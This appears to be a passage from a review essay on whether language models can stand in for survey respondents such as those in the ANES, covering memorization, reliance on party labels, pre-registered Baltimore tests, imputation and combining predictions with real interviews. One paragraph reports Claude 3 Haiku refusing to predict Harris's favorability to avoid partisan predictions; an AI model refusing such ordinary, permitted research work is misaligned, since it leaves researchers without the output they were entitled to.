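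For Trump, the models predicted similar percentages, which were too high compared with three of the polls and 5 to 8 points too low compared with the other two. The largest overestimate, about 10 to 15 points, was relative to an ABC News/Ipsos poll of all adults. A Quinnipiac poll of likely voters, conducted on the same days in August, was one of the two in which Trump did better than predicted. The ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac results must have differed by at least 15 points, so no single prediction could have matched both.

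The polls also differ from the prompt, which asked about people who had voted. Some surveyed all adults, and some let respondents say they hadn't heard enough about the candidate. These differences make an error of a few points hard to interpret, but they cannot explain predictions above 80% for Harris. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from much more text about Trump than about Harris, who had become the candidate only that summer.

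Some models refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku predicted Trump's favorability but not Harris's, and its stated reason was to avoid partisan predictions. The Harris comparison therefore includes only the nine versions that answered, which may not be typical. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* found that the same model's answers could also be inconsistent across exit-poll questions, implying a Harris victory on one and a Trump victory on another.

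Tan and Zrnic provide better evidence of how models simulate individuals' views of politicians, though they too used an approval question rather than a thermometer. They gave GPT-4o the profiles of respondents to 12 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2024, including party, and asked it whether each person approved of the sitting president, Trump or Biden. Among members of the president's own party, roughly 60% to 85% of real respondents approved, depending on the survey and region. In the two most recent surveys, the approval rate in GPT-4o's answers was near 95%. Among members of the other party, 3% to 17% of real respondents approved, compared with almost none of the simulated ones. GPT-4o therefore greatly understated how often people break with their party. Intervals computed by treating its answers as real responses missed the true approval rates in all 48 combinations of survey and region.

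### Older and newer models

ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from its exact errors. Bisbee and colleagues repeated part of their test with GPT-4 in July 2023, but only for Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, and with one answer per person. They did not test GPT-4 on the racial and religious groups for which the older model's ratings varied least.

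Answers from newer models still vary little. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares GPT-4 and Llama models with ANES answers on abortion and immigration, and reports that the simulated members of each subgroup agreed with one another too much. The evidence is less clear on its simplest measure, the share of subgroups in which more than 95% of people gave the same answer. On abortion, that share was 40% for the real subgroups, and 40% and 30% for the two Llama models. The conclusion depends on the whole range of subgroups and on immigration, where the pattern was stronger.

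All nine models in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* never gave some of the answers that people gave in a British survey. On a 0-to-10 question about immigration, people used all 11 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. A model that did this on a thermometer would produce no respondents with cold feelings. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that its simulated answers to the World Values Survey kept only about 24% of the human variance, so their standard deviation was about half the human one. Kumagae and Kaneko found that some models stayed too close to typical respondents on the 2024 ANES, and that more reasoning strengthened this tendency in the two models whose reasoning they varied.

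Some recent results are better. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a study of Mandarin-language survey data, language models had variance ratios of 0.84 to 0.85, where 1 is the human level. A random forest, a standard statistical method trained on real answers, had a ratio of 0.72, although it predicted more individual answers correctly. Any method that gives each person the most likely answer for their profile loses variation, so the problem is not unique to language models. Drawing answers at random from the predicted probabilities avoids part of the loss if the probabilities are not too concentrated.

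Newer models are also still more accurate for some groups than for others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 340 survey respondents. On a question about vaccine safety, the average error for Republicans was 1.4 to 2.7 times the error for Democrats, depending on the model. Groups differed less on a second question, where the clearest pattern was that all three models did worst for people aged 56 and over. Simmons and Savinov found similarly unequal errors in thermometer ratings, but no recent study has yet shown them there.

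Prompt wording still matters. The same 2026 study found that changing the prompt to improve agreement with individuals can make the overall distribution of answers worse. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varied the model, its settings, the prompt and the profile on items from the 2016 ANES. The models included GPT-5-mini. The study used the same twelve items as Argyle and colleagues, none of which is a thermometer rating.

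The large overestimates of Harris and the refusals to answer come from 2024 models, and the changes between April and July 2023 come from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Nobody appears to have repeated the 22 thermometer regressions with a 2026 model, so it is unknown whether coefficients still change sign as often.

The largest gap is that, as of December 2026, no published study appears to report how many degrees separate a model's prediction from each ANES respondent's rating of Trump, Biden or Harris. Zhao and colleagues scored only the overall distribution of ratings, and their prompts already contained the person's ratings of other politicians. Kumagae and Kaneko included 32 numeric scales among their 100 questions but gave no separate results for candidates. The errors in group ratings and presidential approval suggest that a model would probably get the direction right for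 most partisans but predict that too many of them adore their own candidate and despise the other.

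## Whether a match justifies using simulated respondents

Tests on the ANES compare a model's answers with answers that people have already given. Anyone who then uses simulated respondents for something new relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The model's answers match those of ANES respondents.
2. The model infers the answers from the profiles, and does not recall published results or lean on party labels.
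3. The match carries over to new questions, groups and years.
4. A match of that kind is good enough for the intended use.

The evidence for the first premise is uneven. Models predict most partisans' votes well, but they exaggerate differences between groups, and researchers have hardly tested them on turnout. Even a perfect match would not establish the rest of the argument.

### Recalling published results

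Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where ANES results have accumulated for decades. Codebooks list each question with the number of people who gave each answer. Articles and textbooks print tables of vote choice by party, race and education. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) notes that, besides the data files, ANES posts answers in people's own words after removing identifying details. News sites and encyclopedias report the election results.

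Each of these sources would inflate a different score. A model that had learned a codebook's counts could match the marginal distribution without any information about who gave which answer. If it had learned a table of votes by party and race, it could also predict individuals' votes about as well as a lookup in that table. It could reproduce one person's unusual answers only if it had memorized rows of the data files, which is less likely because those files are mostly code numbers. Remembering an election result can also bias predictions. When the prompt left out ideology, GPT-4o's predictions for 2016 and 2020 leaned toward each year's winner.

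Asking a model to recall published survey figures reveals little about whether it has absorbed them. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports 180 attempts to get three models to recall such figures. The prompts named the survey, the year and the question, and allowed the answer "unknown". The models declined every time. In 90 further attempts, the models had to name the source of their own estimates, and they were right in 30. The paper concludes only that the models did not produce literal tables. They may still have absorbed approximate figures without being able to name their source.

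Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, a separate paper from the one on correlation errors, found stronger evidence of memorization. They asked sixteen models what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a question. They then expressed each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate:

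r = V / G.

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the answer options. V is the average of Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ), where θₖ is the true share of people choosing option k. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a model as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and one as accurate as a sample of 345 is typically off by less than 3.

Bang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 23 real respondents across 961 questions from seven survey programs. The figure was 345 for the 21 questions from the GSS, one of the most widely cited American surveys, but between 13 and 79 for the other six programs. They suspect that the model had memorized some GSS results. They did not test the ANES, but results for its core questions are also widely published, so an unusually good match there would warrant the same suspicion.

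### Surveys after the training cutoff

A cleaner test uses a survey conducted after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) did this with the votes of 2,882 respondents to the 2024 ANES. GPT-4.1's cutoff is June 2024, and ANES began interviewing in August, so the training text could not have included these people's answers about that election. It also ends before Kamala Harris became the candidate.

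But a model could still do well on such a test by reproducing patterns from earlier surveys, such as how similar people voted in 2020. ANES repeats its core questions, Trump had already run twice, and the way groups vote changes slowly. Also, 2,171 of the people interviewed before the 2024 election had taken part in earlier studies, and their earlier answers were already public. A stricter test would use only the 3,350 new respondents and report results separately for questions that ANES had never asked before.

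A model's cutoff date does not guarantee that it had no access to the results, because a company may update a model after its first release and a model with web search can look them up. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* therefore treats cutoff comparisons as checks on dates, not as experimental controls.

The ANES may not offer a clean test of the newest models for some time. ANES released its first 2024 data in 2025, so models from late 2026 may have trained on them, and the next presidential election is in 2028. Bang and colleagues instead collected 250 questions from polls conducted between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after all sixteen models had been trained. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents, and they ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys. Memory therefore does not explain why some models do better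 than others, though it may explain the exceptional GSS score.

### Leaning on the party label

A model can infer an answer from a profile and still be applying a stereotype. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tried to find out what models rely on, using 30 policy questions and more than 17,000 respondents from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The abstract gives the number of models as 18, but the main table lists 30. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its section on the three possibilities in the title is still blank. Shor and colleagues chose 2021 because all the models' training data probably covered it, so the design also cannot separate memory from inference.

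Shor and colleagues' evidence on stereotypes is more useful. They report that the models relied heavily on a person's party on every issue. When the researchers placed respondents on a single left-right scale based on all their answers, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones for 26 of 27 models. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, was right 72% of the time and made 35% fewer errors than the majority baseline.

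Shor and colleagues conclude that models fail for rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their detailed figures, which cover only GPT-3.5 Turbo, support this less clearly. The model's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 27 percentage points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans. It picked the wrong majority position on half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with a sixth for white Republicans, but there were only 121 Black Republicans. The average error differed more between the parties, at 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans.

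If a model worked out its answer from the facts in a profile, the order of the facts should not matter. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest estimates of support were at least 10 points apart. Estimates of support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. These gaps exaggerate the usual variation because they compare the extremes of 100 runs; the standard deviation was 1 to 4 points. The draft also doesn't report how much the answers varied when the order stayed the same.

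Chen and colleagues did include that control, and they used newer models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions on the GSS, while repeating the same prompt changed 1.1%. They also found that the models relied extremely heavily on political labels. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real people, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Even with only about 100 simulated people per question and seven political categories, chance alone would produce a figure of only about 6%.

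A model that relies on the party label will predict most votes and most ratings of Trump correctly, because real voters also follow party closely. The label helps much less in predicting who goes to a political meeting. Both parties have members who attend and many more who don't, and a researcher studying participation wants to know how those who attend differ from those who don't.

### New questions in Baltimore

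In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled out the possibility that the model had memorized the answers by recording its predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They used the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. For each of the 1,271 respondents in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 a demographic profile and the person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey but would be in the next one. The researchers registered the predictions and their planned analysis on July 8, 2026, and 1,161 residents later answered the real survey.

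The aim was to rank the questions, for example from the lowest average answer to the highest. Spearman's rank correlation compares the model's ranking with the residents'. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column gives the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

| Questions ranked by | Model and residents | Two halves of the residents |
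|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

These are good results for averages and for three of the four group comparisons. Two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19 for the averages. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have seen earlier answers to them, but leaving them out raised the correlation for averages to 0.80. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few questions, and the 95% interval for the 0.71 runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

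The model was much worse at predicting how answers were distributed. The simulated and human distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. The model also predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the neighborhood of Homeland, but 56% said they knew nothing about it. If a model made a similar error on the ANES, it would give thermometer ratings of politicians for people who have never heard of them.

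It is unclear how much of this carries over to the ANES. The Baltimore questions covered topics like local shops, travel and open windows. Conservatives and liberals differ so little on these that even two halves of the human sample gave different rankings, so the failure on ideology is weak evidence about national politics. The successes depended on having 258 earlier answers from each person, far more than most ANES simulations include in a profile.

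### New populations

Chen and colleagues' cross-domain benchmark of July 2026 shows that results on one survey can be a poor guide to results on another. It used the same four models and the same kinds of prompt for the GSS and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. On the GSS, the best model did at least as well as the lookup by traits, but on the World Values Survey every model was 11 to 22 points less accurate.

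They also tested whether the simulation could identify the group that most strongly holds an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of the GSS comparisons and 72% of the World Values Survey comparisons, and the simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically more than twice the real one. Part of this is probably noise, because the human figures came from the full surveys while the simulated groups were small, and chance tends to widen the largest gap among small groups. Using a more capable model did not help, since Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

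### Adding turnout records and an attitude

If demographic profiles contain too little information, adding relevant facts ought to help. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) tested this in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, written for Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people and so benefits if simulated ones fail. Their profiles of 1,500 members of the firm's panel already included party and ideology. They added voter-file records of whether each person had voted in a 2024 party primary and in that year's general election. One version also included the person's opinion of Trump's tariffs.

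The extra facts had mixed effects. With everything included, GPT-5 came within one point of the human result on which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections. The same version was the least accurate of the four on Trump's job approval and was off by 11.3 points on immigration opinion. Adding the tariff opinion improved agreement with individuals but did not correct the totals. Morris and colleagues added the voting records and an instruction to reason step by step at the same time, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the records.

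In a later test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built 1,000 simulated citizens from census records. They used statistical models based on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to assign each one a likely party, ideology and past vote, and GPT-5.4 gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions. The average error was 2.1 points for Trump's approval and 1.8 for the congressional vote, close to the sampling error of a real poll of the same size. The error was 12.8 points for a question about awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. Predictions of how likely people were to vote were also clearly worse than a real poll's.

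The errors were larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The simulated partisans were too moderate, the opposite of what Shor and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found. The way Morris and colleagues built the profiles may explain the difference. They predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, so the profiles may have included people who are rare in reality, such as Republicans who voted for Harris.

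Verasight's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation of its findings, but academic work shows the same general pattern. Simulations do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly and whose answers depend largely on party.

### Training on a person's own answers

Researchers can also train a model directly on survey answers. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 21 respondents to the 2020 ANES, three from each point on the seven-point ideology scale. Each model learned from one person's answers to 67 policy questions and predicted the same person's answers to 12 others. The researchers recoded all answers as "yes", "neutral" or "no".

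The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate short written arguments that led to the person's real answer. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it wrote several arguments and answers for the same question. The training then reinforced those that scored above the group's average, mainly by matching the real answer.

In the test by Berdoz and colleagues, the best macro-F1 was 45.4 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for random guessing. This is some evidence that a person's known opinions help predict their opinions on new questions, but the predictions were still poor, especially for neutral answers. The test used only policy questions and left out candidate evaluations and thermometers, so the score is no evidence about turnout, participation, vote choice or feelings toward candidates. Each model also needed 67 real answers to predict 12 more.

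*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained small models on up to 1.66 million ANES answers to opinion questions, to predict how groups defined by decade, age, sex, race, region and education answer. The training and validation data came from different respondents, so a good score would show that the model can predict other people's answers to familiar questions, but not that it can predict answers to questions nobody has asked.

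### What different uses require

A model that is too inaccurate to replace a survey could still be useful for something less demanding.

| Use | What the model has to get right | What would show that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretesting questions | How draft questions rank against each other | Predictions registered before similar questions go out |
| Filling in missing answers | The range of answers a particular person might have given | Intervals that contain deliberately hidden answers as often as they should |
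| Sharpening estimates from real interviews | Part of the variation in people's answers | Smaller standard errors than ordinary statistical predictions give |
| Replacing respondents | Everything the study will report | Accurate advance predictions for new questions and for each group of interest |

ANES created the ETS to pretest questions on people from online panels, and a simulation could narrow the list first at almost no cost. Real people would still answer the remaining questions, so an error would waste some space in a questionnaire but would not put a false result into the data. The Baltimore test supports this use for averages and some group differences. It gives less support for using simulation to find questions that everyone answers alike, since the model did poorly at ranking questions by variance and every simulated resident "never" rode a bicycle. It also didn't test whether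 people understand a question, which is much of what a pretest is for. Bafna and colleagues did not examine whether researchers who see the rankings choose better questions, or whether a small human pilot would do as well.

A model that fills in missing answers can draw on everything else the respondent told ANES. For example, it can use a rating of Obama to estimate a skipped rating of Biden, although the same information would be leakage in a test of what the model knows about Democrats. But if every gap is filled with the likeliest answer, the completed data vary too little and the results look too certain. Standard methods therefore draw several plausible values for each gap.

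*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compared six language models with established statistical methods on four American and German surveys, filling in more than five million answers. It found that common prediction scores are poor measures of how well a model fills in missing answers. A proper test would hide known answers in the pattern in which people actually skip questions, because those who skip may differ from those who answer. Filling in ANES answers might also help more for some questions than for others. Almost everyone answers the turnout question, so few answers are missing, and a blank thermometer rating may mean that the person has never heard of the politician and has no feeling to fill in.

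**Combining predictions with interviews.** This approach has the strongest mathematical case. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, used a method called prediction-powered inference. A model predicts an answer for everyone in a large census file and for everyone in the survey, and the survey shows how far off the predictions are on average:

estimate = average prediction in the census file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey.

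Suppose a model predicts 79% turnout in the census file and 80% among survey respondents, of whom 76% say they voted. Its predictions are 4 points too high, so the estimate is 75%. A model that is consistently wrong in one direction does no harm, because the survey corrects it. The estimate becomes more precise if the errors vary less from person to person than the answers do. If the predictions are well scaled and explain a share R² of the variance in the answers, n interviews give about the precision of

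n / (1 − R²).

An R² of 0.10 is therefore equivalent to about 11% more interviews.

Wei and Zhu tried this on 83 questions from the GSS and a national health survey. Statistical models trained on survey answers gave gains equivalent to about 7% to 12% more interviews, while the best language models gave less than 3%. For the 5,521 interviews before the 2024 election, a 3% gain would equal about 165 more interviews. Language models have an advantage when a question is so new that there are no answers to train on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people.

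The method does not correct for nonresponse or false answers. Applied to the 2016 ANES, it would give a more precise estimate of the 76% turnout that respondents reported, which is about 17 points too high. It also needs a census file with the same facts as the profiles, but the census does not ask about party. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* extends the idea to randomized experiments in which researchers have predictions for all participants but real outcomes for only some.

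Bang and colleagues propose a simpler combination, which treats the model as r extra respondents:

estimate = (n × survey result + r × model's prediction) / (n + r).

Combining 100 real people with a model worth 23 respondents is, on average, as accurate as surveying 123 people. This adds almost nothing to a survey as large as the ANES, where even a model worth 49 would increase the roughly 4,480 effective interviews of 2020 by about 1%. Using more models barely helps because they make similar mistakes, and all sixteen together were worth 25 respondents. When the best model was off by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

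Simulated respondents can help more with small groups. In a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for a group were as accurate, on average, as polling 27 of its members when the model had no real results. When the prompt included the result for the whole sample, that number rose to 163. Simply adding the model's predicted difference between the group and the whole population to the real overall result achieved most of this improvement, raising the number to 116. Unlike prediction-powered inference, these estimates aren't corrected using the group's own answers, so they depend on the model's errors being similar to those in earlier tests.

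The best argument for replacing respondents with a simulation is that it costs little, takes minutes, puts no burden on respondents and can cover questions that no one has the money to ask. The recent results on Trump's approval show that a simulation can come close to a real poll. But a simulation that replaces respondents has no human answers to correct it, so all four premises must hold for the particular question and group. Bang and colleagues found that half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst, so a good average gives little assurance about a single new question.

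Simulations are also most accurate where they are least needed. For 44 poll questions repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found that using the earlier result as the prediction was worth 286 respondents, while models given no real results were worth 18 to 86. A researcher who wants to know Trump's approval rating can look up last month's poll. For a question about a new form of political participation, there is no earlier poll, and the researcher cannot tell in advance whether the model will get it badly wrong.
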